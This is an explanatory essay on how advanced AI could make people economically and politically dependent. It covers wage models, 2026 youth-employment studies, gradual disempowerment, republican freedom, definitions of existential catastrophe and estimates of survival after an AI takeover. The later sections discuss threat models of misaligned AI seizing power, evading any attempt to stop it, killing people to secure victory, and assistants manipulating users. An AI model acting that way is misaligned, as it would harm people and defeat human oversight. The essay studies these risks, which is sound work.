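The best-known objection is that earlier machines also destroyed jobs, and people found new ones at higher pay. This happened because a weaver who lost her work to a loom could learn a job that no machine could do. An AI that can learn any job could learn the new ones too. Because of comparative advantage, people would still have labor to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on.

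In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), what happens to wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, people can keep moving to harder tasks. The finite size of the brain suggests that there is one. In that case, wages first rise, because automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then fall, possibly before machines can do everything. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

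Physical work may be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that perceiving, moving and handling things can take far more computing than mathematics does, so people might keep some essential physical jobs and a meaningful share of income. However, Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to need much more compute than others, and this only delays their automation as long as compute keeps growing. People would keep these jobs indefinitely only if machines could never do them with any amount of compute, or if compute stopped growing.

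It may well slow down. Thompson and colleagues point out that chip performance per dollar has been improving more slowly. They also cite a study of visual tasks that computers can already do, such as checking products for defects. The study estimated that in many cases people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Customers may also value a service because a human provides it. Few people would pay to watch robots run a marathon, because much of the appeal is seeing the runners struggle. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that never tires and knows its patient perfectly, and doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. His argument is plausible for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so for sport or friendship.

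If people do want human service for its own sake, that demand could keep wages high. Suppose the owners in the last row of the table always spent 5% of their income on human musicians, waiters and athletes. That would be £250 million, fifty times the wages shown, and it would grow with the economy. These workers would depend on the tastes of a few rich people, but unlike someone who lives on a dividend, they could withhold their labour.

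### Young workers in 2026

Employment records show no general loss of work to AI so far, but young people's employment has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed American payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest.

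Older workers showed no such gap, and total employment at the same firms rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay did not diverge in the same way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education the jobs require, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

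Germany has a similar pattern. On 9 November 2026, the ifo Institute in Munich said that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8% over the same period. The researchers mention other possible causes, including demographic change and longer training.

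Several other studies suggest that AI is not the cause of rising unemployment among young people. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined American survey data for June, July and August 2026 and found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates did not fare significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Their unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not looking for one, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although AI can do much less of the work that those without degrees usually do.

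In Canada, hiring of young people has slowed more in the jobs that AI affects least. Statistics Canada found that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in those jobs between 2022 and 2026, but from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could replace people, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The Harvard economist David Deming blames remote work for young Americans' trouble finding jobs, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports. But the gap in the payroll data persists after controlling for remote work.

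These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a hotel instead adds to the 19% gap but not to unemployment. Together, the findings suggest that some office careers have become harder to enter, that AI is a plausible partial cause, and that most young people still find work.

None of this yet amounts to dependence on the owners of AI. Workers' share of income and the pay of experienced staff would be better measures of that dependence than the unemployment rate of graduates. The difficulty of finding a first job could still lead to wider problems, because a firm that hires no beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff and may then use AI instead.

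### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because none of the three can function without human workers and customers. If AI replaced people in enough roles, this unintended influence would disappear and people's deliberate influence would weaken.

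In the economy, the process would start with competition, because a firm that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster. Workers who expected AI to take over their occupation would stop training for it, and employers would stop paying for the training, so people would become less capable even before AI took over the work. As wages shrank, people would also have less power as customers. Consumers now account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, so much of what it produces is what people want, such as coffee. If AI systems and their owners did most of the buying, the economy would produce more to meet their demand.

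Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to living things that need human hosts. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would usually die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology might flourish without human followers. Human culture could thrive at the same time but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

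Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives rulers a reason to avoid enraging the public. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies that used machines as police would need its citizens even less.

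These changes could reinforce one another. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent rules that would slow them down. Redistribution also has a drawback, because if the government pays everyone an income, it gains economic power over people, who no longer have any over it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are as rich as they are now or richer, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities. Restrepo's model is compatible with the milder outcome. It gives some reason to doubt the worse one, because total wages do not fall in the model, but his argument is weakest where land and energy are scarce.

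Retired people are a good counterexample to the claim that governments serve only those they need. They do little paid work, yet in most democracies they receive generous pensions, partly because so many of them vote. Norway is another counterexample, since it was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Both cases suggest that political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But there has not yet been a democracy in which hardly anyone was needed. Norway still needs Norwegians to pay taxes and staff the police, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

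AI could also help people keep their influence. An honest AI adviser could explain a complicated bill to a voter, or warn her that a new law would weaken her rights. The advice would help only if she could act on it, and it would not remove the competitive pressure on firms and governments to use fewer people.

Many experts are less worried. Those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the existing economic order. Even the ones who expect almost complete automation think people will stay in the economy as consumers and owners of capital. That would protect the owners, but people with no capital would have to rely on them or the state.

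### A cage made of comfort

Varoufakis sees a more personal danger in AI assistants, which he expects to remember everything their users have said, notice hesitation in their voices and anticipate their objections. The assistants' owners could then steer each user towards whichever purchase was most profitable for the company. He thinks users would give up their power gladly and without resentment if they believed that a conscious being understood and cared for them.

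In this account, people could become dependent without losing their jobs. Someone could earn a good salary and still let an AI assistant choose their holidays, news and friends. But the belief that machines are conscious may matter less than Varoufakis thinks. Some drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers without thinking it cared about them. An assistant that was usually right would probably gain a lot of influence even over people who thought it was just a program.

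His remedy concerns who owns AI. He thinks today's AI is not conscious and that treating it as conscious gives its owners more power. He adds that if it were conscious, those owners would have an army of slaves.

In an interview quoted by Plant Based News, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says AI systems will create a financial system too complicated for any human brain to understand. He imagines telling a cow, which has no idea what a bond is, that it will die because changes in bond prices and the value of the dollar have bankrupted its owner, and says that "In 10 years, we could be the cows."

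Most people already live with a financial system they do not understand, and in 2008 many of them lost their homes because of it. But some people did understand it, at least afterwards, and governments could write new rules. If nobody could understand the system, voters would not know what to demand, and regulators would have to rely on AI to judge whether the AI was behaving properly.

The comparison is also less apt because the cow dies as somebody's property, and education would not save it. Farmers keep cows because they need the milk and meat, so a cow is closer to a slave than to a redundant worker. Someone who lives on a payment from a robot company has the opposite problem, because the company needs nothing from her.

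### Is it slavery if people agree to it?

There is a reasonable case for calling this kind of dependence slavery, even if people consent to it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a free country should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all of it. If a company controlled a woman's income, home, bank account and medical care, and shaped what she wanted through an assistant she trusted, it would have more power over her daily life than some slaveholders had over their slaves.

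The case against calling a woman a slave because she depends on a company's payments is that nobody would be treating her as property. The word makes a serious complaint sound like a different one, as it did when people described wage workers as slaves. It also suggests the wrong remedy. Freeing a slave means ending the master's hold on her, but this woman would be worse off if the payments stopped. She needs an income that the company cannot take away and other companies to switch to.

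This second answer better fits most of what Varoufakis describes. As with the user who gladly obeys a chatbot, the test is what would happen if she tried to leave. If she could switch to another assistant in an afternoon and keep her income, she would be a customer, even if her habits were bad. She would be dangerously dependent, but not a slave, if leaving meant losing her home and her doctor. She would become a slave only if the company used that dependence to control her life as an owner would.

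Consent also protects people less over time. The people who first hand over their accounts and decisions may do so enthusiastically, but their children will grow up under an arrangement they did not choose, perhaps without the skills to manage without it. This is a strong reason to keep alternatives open, but it does not by itself make the children slaves, since every generation inherits arrangements it never agreed to, such as its currency and borders.

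## When AI rules people without needing their labour

People might live comfortably under an AI they could not remove. Some philosophers argue that they would still be unfree, however well the AI treated them. Whether such rule would also be an existential catastrophe depends on whether it could end and how much it would stop humanity from achieving.

### The slave with a kind master

Suppose a slave has a master who never beats him, lets him choose his own tasks and gives him every evening off. If freedom only means that nobody stops you from doing what you want, this slave is almost as free as his neighbours. But the master could sell him tomorrow, to pay a debt or on a whim. The slave knows this, so he watches the master's moods and tries to please him.

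The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a slave is unfree even if the master never interferes with him. In a 1997 book on republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome, he argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes it as "independence from arbitrary power". Its older entry, *Republicanism* (2003), begins with the feeling of being in someone else's hands, with no legal or physical recourse and no friends who could help.

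On this account, power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without considering the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A tax inspector interferes in people's lives, but she doesn't dominate them, because she has to follow a law that taxpayers can challenge in court and vote to change. The kind master still dominates, even though he doesn't interfere. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery.

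### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever got control, people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. Much research on AI safety since then has aimed to make such luck more likely by building AI that cares about human welfare. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued in 2023 that a friendly AI would still be our master. His argument has four premises:

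1. People are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power is arbitrary unless the people it affects can challenge its use and, if necessary, stop it.
3. Nobody could stop a superintelligence, because it would outwit any attempt to limit its power.
4. Making a superintelligence friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it could do.

If all four are true, people ruled by a friendly superintelligence would not be free. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should question whether to do AI research at all.

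Sparrow takes from writers on AI safety the claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence, and admits that he can't judge how likely anyone is to build one. People who expect a reliable off switch can therefore reject his conclusion. But many researchers work on making AI friendly because they doubt that an off switch would be enough, so they can't reject it as easily.

Designers could try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow accepts that this might preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing an AI's motives forever would also be dangerous, because its idea of what is good for people might be slightly wrong.

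Sparrow calls the people in his argument slaves, a word republican writers have long used for anyone who lives at another's mercy. This sense is looser than the strict one, because an AI could have that power over people and never use it. A pet is closer to a slave in the strict sense, since its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies.

### States, rules, consent and comfort

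One objection is that people already live under powers they cannot escape. A Norwegian who moves to Sweden still lives under a government, as she would in any other country. Pettit answers that citizens of a well-run democracy control their government together, even though none controls it alone. They can vote it out, sue it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They would have none of these powers over Sparrow's superintelligence.

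Critics of Pettit sometimes argue that a general with a loyal army could stage a coup in any democracy, and if that possibility were enough to make everyone unfree, nobody would ever have been free. But the general needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and each of them could refuse, whereas a superintelligence with its own robots would need nobody's obedience. The comparison with states is more convincing for people who live under a dictator. He already dominates them, so they might gain a good deal from replacing him with a kind AI and lose no freedom.

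An AI might also bind itself to rules. Suppose it publishes a legal code, applies it equally to everyone, hears appeals and makes no exceptions in 200 years. People could then plan their lives, unlike the slave with the moody master. The philosopher Frank Lovett defines arbitrary power as power that no effective external rules or procedures constrain, which suggests asking what would happen if the AI broke its code. If people could do nothing about it, the code would only be a promise, which the kind master could also have made. A second AI might enforce the code, but people would then depend on the goodwill of both. People would be free only if they could enforce the code themselves, and then they would no longer be living under an AI that they could not remove.

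People might consent to such rule. Suppose 60% of the world's adults, tired of war, vote to hand government to an AI permanently. The other 40% would not have agreed to it, nor would anyone born later, and even those who voted for it could not reverse the decision. Consent gives people some control over a ruler only while they can withdraw it, so this vote would explain how the AI came to rule them but would not give them control over it.

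A superintelligence could also produce consent by altering people until they approved of it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

The hardest objection for Sparrow is that welfare might matter more than status. A mother whose child is dying of malaria would probably accept a master who could cure the child, and it would be odd to tell her she was mistaken. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, but he regards this prospect as a threat. He shows that they would lose their freedom, but not that freedom is worth more than everything they might get in return.

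Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want a ruler that people can remove, because nobody can be sure that a kind ruler will stay kind. If there were a 1% chance each century that an AI ruler's treatment of people would permanently worsen, the chance of it staying kind for 10,000 years would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. People who could replace the AI would have a chance to recover from its failures.

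### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "existential risk", defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he considers destroyed if very little of it remains.

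Ord includes two kinds of catastrophe that people could survive. In an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation falls apart everywhere and can never be rebuilt. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a form with little or no value. A small group might enforce a dystopia on everyone else, or people might all hate it but be unable to coordinate a way out. Or most people might want it because they do not realise how much better the world could be. An AI that kept everyone entertained could create something like this last kind of dystopia.

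The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a narrower test. When people survive but lose power, it counts the outcome as existential only if humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing over many decisions is not enough, because people may still be able to change the system's goals or replace it. People can also have meaningful influence without checking every decision or understanding every machine.

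Permanence is the hardest part to establish. A people that has not freed itself after a century might do so in the next, so even very long rule does not prove the loss is permanent. A low estimated chance of recovery does not prove it either, according to the paper, because an estimate reflects what people know and not what has happened. Anyone who calls AI rule permanent would have to explain why it would not end through revolt, negotiation, outside help or a fault in the AI.

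People can lose influence permanently without any disaster, for instance by handing over decisions gradually, so the paper adds up two sources of risk. In simplified notation,

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + R

where C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss once that catastrophe happens, and R is the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C has a 20% chance, Q is 90% and R is 3%. The total is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.03, or 5%. Someone who worried only about visible disasters would miss more than half of this risk.

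### Four futures

The table applies the three definitions to four futures. The two that turn on how much people lose are the hardest to classify.

| Future | Bostrom | Ord | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of cruel servitude, then recovery | No | No | No |
| Permanent rule by a kind AI | Yes, if it drastically limits what people could become | Yes, if little of humanity's potential remains | Yes, if the loss of influence curtails humanity's future |
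| Permanent world dictatorship by humans who rely on AI | Yes, if it is repressive | Yes, as an enforced dystopia | Depends on whose influence counts |
| Human extinction | Yes, unless other intelligent life fulfils the potential | Yes, unless worthy successors survive | Yes, unless successors preserve humanity's prospects |

The term "existential catastrophe" describes damage to humanity's future, so it is a poor guide to how much people suffer. Thirty years of forced labour under a cruel AI might kill hundreds of millions of people and still not be an existential catastrophe, if the survivors could rebuild and govern themselves. The Atlantic slave trade, which carried off about 12.5 million Africans over more than three centuries, would not have met any of these definitions either.

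Permanent rule by a kind AI could count as a catastrophe even if nobody suffered. Suppose the AI gives everyone on Earth a long and healthy life, but lets nobody leave and uses the rest of the galaxy for its own purposes. Humanity would lose almost everything it might have achieved, but someone who thinks a good future means a few billion happy people on one planet would see a much smaller loss. The paper acknowledges that such cases involve value judgements, including which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

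What the AI does with the galaxy also matters. Ord says that "humanity" in his definition includes any new moral agents that people create. If the AI filled the galaxy with minds that lived well, some people would see this as the fulfilment of humanity's potential. Others would say that a future chosen by an AI was not humanity's, however pleasant it was. Neither group would see humanity's potential as fulfilled if the AI built only factories that benefited nobody.

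### A dictator with AI

A human dictator could also rule people without needing their labour. This would not be a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but Bostrom included a repressive totalitarian world government in his 2002 list of existential risks.

Dictatorships have often ended because rulers depended on other people. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Foreign armies have removed other dictators, and successors have often relaxed the system after a ruler's death, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao. A world dictator with robot soldiers would face neither foreign armies nor a mutiny. Even his death might not relax the system, because an AI trained on his wishes could keep enforcing them.

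Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or longer. Copies of the AI in different places could check one another for errors more precisely than human officials passing on a founder's ideas could. This would require reliable alignment, because an AI whose goals drifted would eventually stop enforcing a dictator's wishes. Research on making AI obey its users could therefore make a takeover by AI less likely but a permanent dictatorship more feasible.

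*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not settle whether humanity is disempowered if a few people keep full control. Humanity as a whole arguably still has influence, but almost every human being has lost it. Whether humanity as a whole has influence would make little difference to the people under such a ruler. But a dictator is human, and some of what he wants, such as music, good food or a future for his grandchildren, is probably good for other people too, whereas an AI's goals might have nothing in common with theirs.

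Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has proposed a way to avoid rule by either AI or a small group of people. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which he describes his team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would replace the race between companies with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. That would leave time to solve alignment and help to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

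### Who would survive a takeover?

In September 2026 Kokotajlo warned that advanced AI could turn humanity into a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo, while AI systems reshaped the world. IBTimes UK presented this possibility as a prediction in its headline, *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026).

An AI that found people interesting without being fond of any of them would be more like a zookeeper than a pet owner. Zookeepers feed the animals, treat their illnesses and decide which ones breed. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe because the breeding programme already had enough animals with similar genes. People kept this way would be slaves in the strict sense.

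Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to keep humans even in a zoo. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that it could learn about the world without feeling anything like curiosity, just as chess programs win without feeling dedicated to the game. If it did want interesting things around, they add, it could probably make something more interesting out of the matter in human bodies.

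Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks many people would probably survive if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die on average. He puts the chance of complete extinction at about 25%, and expects about 35% of people to die on average if there is no extinction, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

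The main danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial expansion. AI systems that built factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and people would die as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. An AI might also keep people alive because someone else, such as an alien civilisation that valued human survival, would reward it for doing so.

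Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have such a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that the motive would still fail to save people at about 20%. It might fail because the AI is too impatient to accept any delay, or because several AI systems are racing one another and can't agree to slow down. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough to save people. He expects further deaths from the takeover itself, since an AI might kill people to make its victory more certain.

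One reader of his notes accepted much of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that developers who made an AI care about people properly would probably have prevented the takeover too. If they had only partly succeeded, the AI might prefer simulated people who praised it all day. If the chance of a small motive is 12.5% instead of 85%, the 70% estimate falls to about 10%. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is little evidence to decide between these numbers.

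Keeping people alive would take few resources, which partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about curiosity. People would not have to be the most interesting use of all matter if the AI was willing to use a billionth of that matter to keep them alive. But the AI's goals would still have to include humans in particular, and an AI whose only goal was to have as many computers as possible would have no reason to spare even that much.

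Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* gives a different reason to expect survivors. It argues that an AI that tried to exterminate people would face sabotage, coordinated resistance and guerrilla warfare from remote islands and mountains, so it would do better as a "cruel optimizer" that kept people alive. This argument works only while people could still hurt the AI, because resistance would no longer protect anyone once the AI was secure. But an AI that feared resistance would also have a reason to kill many people quickly, and Redwood Research's notes treat a weaker AI as more likely to kill a large share of the population for this reason.

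Other people who discuss takeover also think death is not certain. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%. These figures don't cover how the survivors would live. An AI could preserve the Earth as it is, or it could destroy the environment and keep people in a shelter, which Greenblatt thinks would take fewer resources.

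### Could servitude be worse than extinction?

A takeover that leaves people comfortable is enormously better than one that kills them for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, but those who care mainly about what civilisation could achieve over millions of years may see little difference, since an AI would control almost all of that future in either case. Greenblatt therefore thinks people should act much the same now whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely.

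Permanent servitude would be worse than extinction if the lives in it were bad enough. Extinction rules out all future human lives, good and bad. Suppose an AI instead keeps eight billion people in constant agony for 1,000 years and prevents them from dying out. Together they would suffer eight trillion years of agony, with nothing good to offset it. If a year like that is worse for a person than no longer existing, extinction would have been better from the start, and each further year makes the difference larger.

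David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use "s-risks" to mean risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. An AI that spread through space could run vast numbers of conscious digital minds, so the victims might greatly outnumber everyone who has ever lived. Some philosophers believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering, so they would rank such a future below extinction even if most of the minds in it were happy.

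Ordinary servitude would probably not be this bad. Enslaved people have raised children, made music and risked their lives to escape, and most did not choose death. Survivors could also hope for change, which extinction rules out. Permanent servitude rules it out too, by definition, but people living under it might never know that it was permanent, and neither would those who had to choose between servitude and extinction in advance. Someone who wrongly believed that nobody could ever escape might prefer extinction when freedom was only a century away.

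It is also unclear why an AI with no use for human labour would make people suffer. Greenblatt says it might have picked up strange preferences about people during training, or it might hurt or threaten them to put pressure on someone else who cared about them. He considers such motives unlikely, but an unlikely outcome can still deserve attention if it is bad enough. If extreme, lasting suffering had a 1% chance after a takeover and extinction had a 25% chance, someone who considered the suffering more than 25 times as bad would have more reason to work on preventing it than on preventing extinction.
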